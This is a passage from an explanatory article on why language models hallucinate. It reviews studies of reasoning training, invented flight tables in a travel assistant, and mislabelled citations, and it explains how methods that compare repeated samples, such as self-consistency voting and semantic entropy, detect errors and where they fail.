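The researchers compared reasoning models of each type with the model they came from, or the nearest version available, on about 4,300 SimpleQA questions and 18,000 from TriviaQA. Here is a selection of the results, as percentages of right answers before and after:

| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | both | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
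| Qwen3-32B | both | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | reinforcement only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | reinforcement only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | examples only | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | examples only | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models trained both on examples and by reinforcement improved on both tests, although some gains were under one point. The three trained only by reinforcement and the five trained only on examples mostly got worse.

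Yao and colleagues found two behaviors that were more common in the models that got worse. In the first, which they call flaw repetition, the model appears to make several attempts at a question but repeats the same mistake in different words. In the second, the model's answer doesn't match the conclusion of its reasoning. These models were also less well calibrated, so the probability they gave an answer was a poorer guide to whether it was right. Their internal activity had also lost some of the information about whether an answer was right.

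These tests count only right answers, so they don't distinguish hallucinations from abstentions, and a model that had learned to say "I don't know" would look worse on them. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero lost two-thirds of its right answers on TriviaQA, but it seems unlikely to have forgotten that many facts. Endless loops and answers that don't match the reasoning would explain much of the loss. The scheme also doesn't account for o3, which presumably had a full course of training and still made more false claims than o1.

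Li and Ng, in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), attribute these models' hallucinations to reinforcement learning itself. They analyse the training mathematically and identify three causes. When the model rarely finds the right answer, its few successes change its weights erratically (high-variance gradients). The model has to keep its output fairly random to find right answers at all, and random output contains more errors. Training can also settle on a strategy that produces false answers but that no small change would improve (a spurious local optimum).

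Their remedy checks each step of the reasoning against supplied evidence during training, and rewards or penalises the tokens in that step accordingly. In experiments with Qwen2.5 and Llama models, this reduced hallucination and improved the reasoning. The result is consistent with the AAAI example. If training rewards only the final answer, a lucky guess backed by an invented list of fellows gets the same reward as a fact the model recalled.

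### The strongest models in late 2026

The models in these experiments are now more than a year old, and newer ones make far fewer errors. When Jackson and colleagues introduced AA-Omniscience in 2025, GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. It gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, or 81% of those it did not get right. The current version of the test is harder because it leaves out questions that most models had learned to answer.

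Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader, at three levels of effort. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so accuracy minus the net score is the percentage of wrong answers.

| Effort | Right | Net score | Wrong | Partly right or abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | 10% |
| Xhigh | 78% | 65 | 13% | 9% |
| Max | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% |

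Over this range, more effort gave Fable 5.2 slightly more right answers, and its errors clearly did not rise as they did for GPT-5 mini. The published figures are too imprecise to show that errors fell, because rounding could put each value in the "wrong" column off by about a point. All three settings are also at the upper end of the effort range. If a model gets most of its benefit from the first stretch of reasoning, a comparison with low effort or none would be more informative.

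Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest hallucination rate on the list. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered 4% wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. Fable 5.2 at maximum effort answered wrongly on about 57% of the questions it did not get right, but it still has the higher net score because it gets so many questions right.

Carbon may also show the older pattern of hallucinating more at higher effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon at high effort led the test when Google announced it in October. Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026) notes that it nevertheless hallucinated more than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, on a test of factual knowledge. In the current ranking, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort are both at 4%, and the next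 model is at 8%. If that ranking includes Carbon at high effort, its rate must be at least 8%, twice its rate at medium effort. This is only an inference from the top three places, but it fits what Franzen reported.

### A flight search that never ran

A false statement can also carry over from one reply to the next, because a chat model reads its own earlier replies as part of the conversation. Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, documents this in a test version of a commercial travel assistant that finds flights bookable with loyalty points. The test version, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, rebuilds an earlier design in which the model receives the flights as text and writes out a new table in each reply. Hoang compared it with the version customers use, in which a program stores and filters the search results and the model never retypes them.

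In one conversation, a user asked for flights from London Heathrow to Rome. The search should have returned 48 flights, but because of a fault it never ran. The user then narrowed down the results:

| The user asked for | Flights that matched | Flights the model listed |
|---|---|---|
| Those under 10,800 points | 27 | 2 |
| Only morning departures | 19 | 2 |
| Those with at least two seats | 17 | 2 |
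| The cheapest one | 1 | 1 |
| All the morning ones again | 19 | 2 |
| The three earliest | 3 | 2 |

The model had invented two flights, BA234 for 10,000 points and VS123 for 9,500. Neither was in the search data, and the real flights under the user's price limit all cost 7,500 points. But British Airways and Virgin Atlantic are plausible carriers for a London departure, both invented prices were below the limit, and the output had the right format. The model sorted and filtered flights that did not exist for five more turns. In another conversation with the same fault, it invented two flights from New York to London, then three more when the user raised the price limit.

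The prompt was part of the cause, because its worked examples had taught the model to answer when it should have searched. After Hoang fixed the prompt, the model invented tables less often, but it still did so in 19 replies where it had no flight data at all. Across 1,306 replies from before and after the fix, it never invented a table when it had received the one the user was asking about, though it made many other errors with real data, mostly by leaving out rows.

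Errors also tended to persist. After a faulty reply, the next one was faulty 72% of the time, compared with 31% after a correct reply. Some of that gap would arise simply because some conversations are harder than others. Hoang traced individual flights and found that at most 30% of the traceable failures came from reusing an earlier faulty table. Hoang did not vary how long the model reasoned, so the study doesn't measure its effect. It does show that this kind of build-up is easy to stop. In the customer version, the program displayed an empty table when the search failed, so the user could see that something had gone wrong.

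### Real papers in the wrong journals

A prompt can also require something that the model cannot supply from memory. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, such as diffusion models. Researchers in these areas publish mostly at conferences, so the best-known papers usually aren't journal articles. The prompt required a volume, issue and page numbers for every article and allowed no explanations, so the model had no way to indicate that it could recall fewer than ten.

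Each model produced 250 references with reasoning and 250 with little or none. Twenty students looked them up on Google Scholar, and Niimi checked the results. The last row of the table follows by subtraction.

| | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | Gemini 3 Flash, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, openly not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
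| Real paper, passed off as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| No such paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these problems | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

Without reasoning, the models mostly ignored the restriction and listed conference papers they remembered well. With reasoning, they followed the restriction far more often, but also relabelled about twice as many papers. For example, Autoformer, a paper on time-series forecasting, appeared at the NeurIPS conference, but a model attributed it to an IEEE journal and made up a volume, issue and page numbers. The models also invented more papers outright, although the increase for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Many of the invented papers were surveys, which are easy to make up because almost any topic could plausibly have one.

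Niimi concludes that reasoning models replace honest violations of the instructions with distortions that are harder to detect. That is true of some of the references, but the last row suggests a more favourable reading. References with none of these problems replaced most of the conference papers that disappeared from GPT-5.2's lists, so reasoning mainly helped the model follow the prompt. The number of entirely accurate references, counting conference papers, rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini 3 Flash.

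The distortions still matter because they are harder to notice than invented papers. A search for an invented paper finds nothing, but a search for the relabelled Autoformer paper finds a real article with the right title and authors. Only a reader who also compares the journal and page numbers will notice that the reference is false.

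## Why repeated samples contradict each other, and what that reveals

Exposing the relabelled Autoformer paper takes an outside source, but a reader can detect some inventions just by asking the model the same question again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, what the protein stard10 does. The correct answer is that it transfers lipids (fats). In different runs, the model answered that stard10:

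- inhibits a signalling pathway called mTOR;
- regulates the cell's internal skeleton during migration and division;
- inhibits an enzyme called Dmc1 during the production of sex cells;
- promotes the breakdown of lipids in the liver.

Each answer is fluent and specific, and only the last is close to the truth. Someone who saw just one of the others would have little reason to doubt it.

A model that has not stored an answer usually spreads probability over many candidates of the right type, and each run draws one of them. The rest of the text then follows from that draw, as the invented list of AAAI fellows followed from the guess of 2005. A new run's context doesn't include the previous run's text, so the model draws again. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. If the prompt had also asked for his star sign, the three runs would probably have given Cancer,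 Gemini and Capricorn, each correct for its date.

Different models also contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different plausible title, and they placed the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. All the titles and years were wrong.

### When agreement is evidence

Methods that compare samples rely on a short argument:

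1. If a model knows a fact, its samples converge on one answer.
2. If it does not know the fact, its samples scatter over many answers.
3. Agreement between samples is therefore evidence that the answer is true.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the first two points with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability because its training data mention Messi often. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely.

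Even two samples can provide strong evidence about whether a model knows a fact. Suppose the model gives the correct answer in 90% of samples when it knows the fact, and picks at random from twenty equally likely candidates when it doesn't. Two samples will then agree about 81% of the time if it knows the fact and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the model knows the fact by about 16. If the probability was 50% beforehand, it rises to 94%.

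*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, tested the argument by asking models each question 100 times and recording the most frequent answer. For every model, the more often that answer came up, the more likely it was to be correct. For o1-preview, frequency and accuracy roughly matched, so an answer that appeared in 70 of 100 samples was right about 70% of the time. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) found that repetition can also be a better guide to whether an answer is correct than the probability the model assigns to it, at least for questions with more than one possible reading.

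Neither of the first two premises always holds. A model may have stored a fact but recall it so unreliably that its samples contradict each other. It may also lack the fact and give the same wrong answer every time, for instance because it has learned a common myth.

### Voting on the answer

Self-consistency voting uses agreement to choose an answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it as a method with three steps:

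1. Prompt the model to reason step by step, using a few worked examples.
2. Sample several chains of thought instead of taking only the likeliest one.
3. Discard the reasoning and return the most common final answer.

In symbols, with m samples whose final answers are a₁, …, aₘ, the method returns

argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is one if sample i gave the answer a and zero otherwise. The sum counts the votes for a, and "argmax" picks the answer with the most.

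Wang and colleagues expected this to work because correct chains of thought can use different steps but should reach the same answer, while incorrect ones are less likely to agree. One of their problems describes a 60-mile bike trip with a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. When PaLM-540B, a Google model, picked the most likely token at every step, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains gave the correct answer, 25. One subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

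The table shows PaLM-540B's accuracy with one chain of thought and with a vote over 40.

| Test | One chain | Vote over 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AQuA (mathematics) | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions, closed-book) | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop questions, closed-book) | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Voting helped with closed-book questions, but less than with mathematics. It also helped a weak model less, raising UL2-20B's score on GSM8K only from 4.1% to 7.3%. In most cases the first 5 or 10 samples gave most of the benefit.

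Because the vote counts only final answers, it can return a correct answer supported by false claims. Wang and colleagues asked a model whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. In one sampled chain, the model correctly answered no but cited inaccurate populations for the two cities.

Newer models have less to gain on tests like these. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, had a second model pick the most consistent answer from up to 20 samples. On HotpotQA, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 points, or one question out of 250, while using nearly 20 times as many tokens. With 15 samples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics problems rose from 98% to 99.6%. Loo considers the extra computation wasteful for such small gains. That is fair for easy problems, but the MATH-500 gain did remove four-fifths of the remaining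 errors.

### A stored fact and a missing fact

Suppose that a model has stored a fact but recalls it unreliably. It gives the right answer with a probability of 40% and each of twelve wrong answers with a probability of 5%. A single sample is wrong more often than not. But to win a vote, the right answer doesn't need a majority. It only has to come up more often than each of the wrong answers, and on average it comes up eight times as often as any one of them. If the system breaks ties at random, the chance that the vote is right grows quickly:

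| Samples | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 20 | 97% |
| 40 | 99.9% |

Now suppose the fact is missing from the model, which gives each of twenty answers a probability of 5%. The vote still returns an answer, because one of them gets the most votes or wins the tie-break. Whether the model is sampled once or forty times, that answer has at most a 5% chance of being right, and no chance if the truth is not among the twenty.

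Telling these cases apart requires the full set of samples, not just the winning answer. The entropy of the model's answers is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, for the missing fact and zero for a fact that the model gives every time. It is also high for the unreliably recalled fact, at about 3.1 bits, because the wrong answers are just as scattered. The share of the most common answer separates the missing fact from the unreliably recalled one more clearly. With many samples, it settles near 5% for the missing fact and near 40% for the unreliably recalled one.

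A voting system should therefore abstain when the number of samples that agree falls below a threshold. The table shows what different rules would do in the two cases.

| Rule | Stored fact | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 samples, always answer | answers every time, 85% right | answers every time, at most 5% right |
| 10 samples, answer if at least 4 agree | answers 63% of the time, 98% right | answers 2% of the time, at most 5% right |
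| 40 samples, answer if at least 10 agree | answers 98% of the time, nearly always right | answers less than 0.1% of the time |

With ten samples, the threshold blocks almost every guess about the missing fact, but it also sometimes blocks the stored fact. With forty samples, it almost never blocks the stored fact.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a similar advantage from abstaining in AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 0–2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6–14 points for three of the four models tested, but left 38–46% of the tasks unanswered. Stricter thresholds gave fewer errors and fewer answers, so the best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none. The level of agreement was an imprecise estimate of accuracy, differing from it by 9–17 points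 on average, depending on the model.

Voting does not help when a model's most likely answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a single sample has a 30% chance of being right, but a vote over many samples has almost none. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that this often happens with small models on hard science problems. Agreement among a few samples did not reliably show on which problems voting would help.

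### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

Voting requires answers short enough to count. Two biographies of the same person will never match word for word, and each may contain a mixture of true and false statements. SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, therefore checks each sentence separately:

1. Have the model write the passage once at temperature zero.
2. Sample 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1.
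3. Compare each sentence of the original passage with each of the 20 samples. In the most accurate version, a language model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the sample supports the sentence.
4. Count a "Yes" as 0, a "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and average over the samples.

A sentence that 18 of 20 samples support scores 0.1 and is probably true, while one that only two support scores 0.9 and is probably a hallucination. The score for the whole passage is the average of its sentence scores.

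A version that needs less compute replaces the language model with a small classifier trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails or contradicts another. The version that needs the least compute finds the word in each sentence that occurs least often across all the samples, since a name or date that appears only once is suspicious.

For their test, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They found errors in 73% and judged 40% to be entirely hallucinated. The table shows how well different methods found the false sentences and the true ones. Each score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how often the sentences a method flags are false (or true) as it flags more of them. A perfect method scores 100.

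| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| Average probability GPT-3 gave its own words | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, classifier | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language model | 93.4 | 67.1 |
| Language model with the real Wikipedia paragraph | 93.6 | 73.1 |

The score of 93.4 is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-3 wrote so many false sentences that random guessing already scores 73. Surprisingly, GPT-3's own samples were almost as useful for finding false sentences as the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article, though the Wikipedia paragraph was more useful for confirming true ones.

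The language-model version takes a lot of computation because it checks each sentence against each sample. The passages average eight sentences, so checking one against 20 samples takes about 160 calls to the checking model, in addition to generating the samples. Four samples did nearly as well as 20 at ranking whole passages by accuracy.

### Semantic entropy

Short answers can also differ in wording while meaning the same thing. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three different texts, so a program that compares texts would conclude that the model is uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by measuring entropy over meanings:

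1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Compare each new answer with one member of each existing group. If each entails the other, given the question, put the new answer in that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

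The second step puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" entail each other, so they have the same meaning. "It happened on 1 October 1998" entails "It happened in 1998", but not the other way round, so these two go into separate groups. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment.

If P(C) is the rescaled probability of group C, the semantic entropy is

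SE = −Σ P(C) · log₂ P(C)

where the sum runs over the groups. (Farquhar and colleagues use natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) When calculating the probability of an answer, they average over its tokens, so that a long answer does not seem improbable just because of its length.

If a company does not reveal its model's token probabilities, P(C) can be the share of samples in each group, which worked about as well. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is zero. If eight mean one thing and two another, it is about 0.7 bits. If all ten differ in meaning, it is about 3.3 bits, the highest possible value for ten samples.

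The method sometimes groups answers incorrectly. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB started its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although both were correct. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the Oxford group behind the study, describes the opposite mistake. When asked what encephalitis inflames, a model gave "brain" and "central nervous system", and the method treated them as the same answer.

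### How well semantic entropy finds errors

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for answers that are "arbitrary and incorrect", which they call confabulations. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used for sampling. This definition excludes errors that a model makes every time, such as myths it learned in training and systematic mistakes in reasoning. Kim, Gal and colleagues later used "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for errors that persist no matter how the question is worded.

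The researchers tested six open models, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 400 questions from each of five sets. The sets contained trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, Google searches, and school mathematics. Some sets normally include a passage containing the answer, but the researchers left it out because the models would have made too few errors to study. For each question, they graded one answer sampled at a temperature of 0.1 and used ten others to calculate the semantic entropy.

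| Method | AUROC, averaged over 30 combinations of model and question set |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wording | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

An AUROC of 0.790 means that a randomly chosen right answer has lower semantic entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time. The method is therefore useful, but it misranks about one pair in five. The test counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors that the method was never meant to catch, so the method probably does better on arbitrary errors alone. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model sizes and types. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked better in larger models, so the ranking of the two methods may not hold for today's strongest models.

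The researchers also tested GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but were not widely documented online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Overall, semantic entropy again detected false claims better than the alternatives. But when the system discarded the most suspicious 20% of claims or more, asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true worked slightly better.

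Scattered answers don't always mean that the model lacks the fact, although Farquhar and colleagues attribute these errors to a lack of knowledge. In one of their examples, a model asked which mutation the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives G12D. It may well have stored the right answer and retrieved it unreliably, as in the 40% example. In either case, high semantic entropy is a good reason not to trust a single answer, but it is weaker evidence about whether voting or longer reasoning could find the right one.

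### The cost of comparing samples

Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and comparing them adds more. Sorting them into groups by meaning takes nine comparisons if all ten mean the same thing and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison checks entailment in both directions. OATML suggests that about five samples are enough and estimates the total computation at around ten times that of a single answer.

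The number of tokens needed for repeated sampling was easier to accept when answers were a sentence long. With Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, ten samples would probably take over 200,000 tokens.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduced the number of samples needed by estimating the entropy more carefully. Their method starts with an assumption about how many meanings the answers to a question tend to have, then updates the estimate after each sample. It also uses the probability of each sampled answer. If the first answer has a probability of 95%, for example, all other meanings together can have at most 5%, so the entropy is probably low. The method stops sampling once the estimate is precise enough, so it takes more samples on harder questions. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the original method to detect hallucinations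 equally well.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) lists several methods that need only one answer instead of repeated samples, such as measuring the probability the model assigned to each word it generated. These methods add almost no computation, but they can't compare the meanings of different answers.

### Voting on closed-book questions

Zhao and colleagues tested voting by giving five reasoning models questions from SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric and taking votes over 1, 5, 10 and 15 samples.

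Accuracy mostly stayed flat. o3-mini's accuracy did not change with 15 times as much computation. GPT-5 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained about one point on SimpleQA with the first five samples and nothing after that. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the most, by 4 points on SimpleQA.

However, wrong answers became less common in every model, falling by about 5 points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Longer reasoning had increased wrong answers from GPT-5 mini and o3-mini, so for these two models, the effect of extra computation depended on how it was used.

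Zhao and colleagues then looked at questions that a model got wrong with one sample but not with a vote over 15 samples. The table shows how often the model abstained under the vote. In the remaining cases, it answered correctly.

| Model | Abstained, SimpleQA | Abstained, FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 73.9% | 85.5% |
| o3-mini | 79.6% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.1% | 33.3% |
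| Qwen3-8B | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.6% | 98.6% |

Voting probably produces so many abstentions because wrong answers differ and split the vote, while every "I don't know" counts toward the same answer. Suppose a model abstains in 20% of samples and gives each of sixteen wrong dates in 5%. A single sample is wrong 80% of the time, but "I don't know" nearly always wins a large vote. The vote then works much like an agreement threshold. This happens only if the model already abstains fairly often. Qwen3-8B fits this explanation, since it declined to answer about two-thirds of SimpleQA questions even with a single sample.

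Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, as two-thirds of the errors that voting removed on FACTS Parametric became correct answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may have stored more of the relevant facts, or that a Google model may do better on questions that resemble Google searches. Either way, many of its errors on this test were probably recall failures, which voting can correct.

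## When repeated samples agree on a wrong answer

Comparing samples exposes errors only if the errors differ from one sample to the next. If a model repeats a myth in every sample, voting and semantic entropy cannot distinguish it from a correct answer repeated just as consistently.

The samples don't have to be unanimous to mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives one wrong answer with a probability of 60%, the right answer with 30% and another wrong answer with 10%. A single sample is right 30% of the time. In a vote over three samples, the right answer gets at least two votes 21.6% of the time. All three samples differ another 10.8% of the time, and a random tie-break then picks the right answer in a third of those cases, which adds 3.6%. The vote is therefore right only about 25% of the time, and more samples make it worse:

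| Samples | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 40 | 2% |
| 100 | less than 0.1% |

An agreement threshold of 10 samples out of 40 doesn't reject the wrong answer, because about 24 samples agree on it. The entropy is also low, at 1.3 bits, versus 3.1 bits for the stored fact that a model recalled in 40% of samples. A system that uses low entropy as a sign of correctness would therefore accept the wrong answer before the stored fact.

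Agreement between samples is evidence that an answer is correct only if samples agree less often when the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to some questions in 90% of samples, and one particular wrong answer to each of the others in 90% of samples. Two samples will match about 81% of the time on both kinds of question, so a match is no evidence either way.

### Errors that never vary

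In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's answer to each question at temperature zero, then drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. They called every other error inconsistent.

This is a strict definition. The wrong answer in the example above, with its 60% probability, would appear in all 15 samples less than 0.1% of the time, so voting fails on many questions that Tan and colleagues would not count. But a temperature of 0.5 makes samples more alike. If a model chooses between two answers with a single token and gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, the more likely answer rises to about 99% at 0.5. The chance that all 15 samples agree on it then rises from 21% to 83%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues count would probably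 vary at a temperature of 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy.

The researchers counted both kinds of error on trivia and science questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A larger model therefore makes fewer errors, but resampling can reveal a smaller share of those that remain. These models date from 2024, and the trend may not extend to much stronger ones.

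Tan and colleagues then tested how well different methods separate each kind of error from right answers, using equal numbers of each kind. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the set of science questions.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
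| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy fell to slightly below chance at detecting self-consistent errors, with AUROCs from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two sets of questions. Self-consistent errors hardly ever vary between samples, whereas right answers sometimes do, so the errors can look a little more trustworthy than the right answers.

Much of this drop follows from the definition, since a method that looks for disagreement will miss errors that were selected because the samples agree. The other three rows are more informative because those methods don't compare samples and still did worse. The classifier did best, which suggests that some sign of these errors is present in the model's internal activity even when there is none in its answers.

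### Agreement on hard science questions

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each has four options, and the wrong ones were chosen to look plausible, so the set is well suited to finding cases where models agree on an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed samples that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each participant drew 50 samples for each question they ran.

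In 77% of these runs, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on an answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached the same level of agreement in 62% of runs on the same questions, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those cases. The larger model was more consistent but not more accurate. Its majority answer was right in 48% of all runs, compared with 52% for the smaller model.

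The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with one prompt and known versions. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did (89% of samples on average, against 82%), but both models got 48% of the questions right. Within each model, higher agreement was only weakly correlated with higher accuracy. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step made agreement somewhat more trustworthy. Among runs with at least 80% agreement, the share with a wrong majority fell from 39% to 28%.

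*When Self-Consistency Backfires* measures how often voting does harm on these questions, by comparing a single sample with a vote over 64 samples for two small models:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered the chance of a right answer | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because the gains were larger than the losses. A right answer that loses the vote had a probability below 50%, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 points. But a right answer can win with just over a quarter of the samples, in which case voting raises accuracy by almost 75 points. The largest loss on any question was 47 points and the largest gain was 70. Qwen's results are the better evidence because Llama-3-8B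 barely beats random guessing on this test.

Majority answers were often wrong even when the samples strongly agreed. When at least three-quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The model's confidence in its final answer letter was no better a guide. Even when a Qwen sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically favored its chosen letter over the next-best option by hundreds of millions to one. By then, its reasoning had in effect settled the answer, so the variation between samples probably comes from earlier in the text, where different runs reason differently.

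### A fixed preference for the wrong answer

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to find out how much of this agreement comes from a steady preference for one wrong answer. For each run of 50 samples in which a wrong answer won, they:

1. used the same model's other runs on that question to estimate how often it gives the right answer and each wrong one;
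2. simulated many runs of 50 independent samples with those probabilities;
3. kept the simulated runs in which a wrong answer won.

They then calculated

φ = average agreement in the simulated runs / average agreement in the real runs

where agreement is the share of samples that gave the winning answer. A φ of 1 means that the model's preferences on each question fully account for the agreement. On GPQA Diamond, φ was between 0.81 and 0.93. When the simulation instead spread the wrong samples evenly over the possible wrong answers, it reproduced only about a third to a half of the agreement on either of Ding's tests. So the samples mostly behave like independent draws from a lopsided distribution, and drawing more of them only measures the lopsidedness more precisely.

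On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, φ was lower, between 0.59 and 0.78. Differences between participants' prompts could explain this. If each prompt led the model to favour a different wrong answer, the samples within a run would agree more than the pooled preferences predict. Zhang and colleagues found that letting preferences vary between runs more than accounted for the gap. When they sampled five open models themselves using one procedure, φ was close to 1 on both tests. This is consistent with the explanation but can't confirm it, because the models differed as well as the prompts.

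None of this explains why a model prefers a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later fine-tuning, but they tested neither. Ding suggests that training a model on human feedback can concentrate its probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. This is also untested as a cause of these errors, although OpenAI reported in 2023 that such training can worsen calibration.

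One narrower cause, a bias towards certain option positions, has experimental support. When Ding shuffled the answer options, part of the agreement followed an option's position instead of its content. A model that leans towards option C will tend to pick it in repeated samples, whatever answer it contains. This bias can't explain the agreement on open questions such as those in SciQ or AIME.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

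In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on and off, keeping the weights, prompts and sampling settings the same. Each model answered every problem eight times. Because each model was compared with itself, differences in training or size could not explain any difference in how often its answers agreed on an error.

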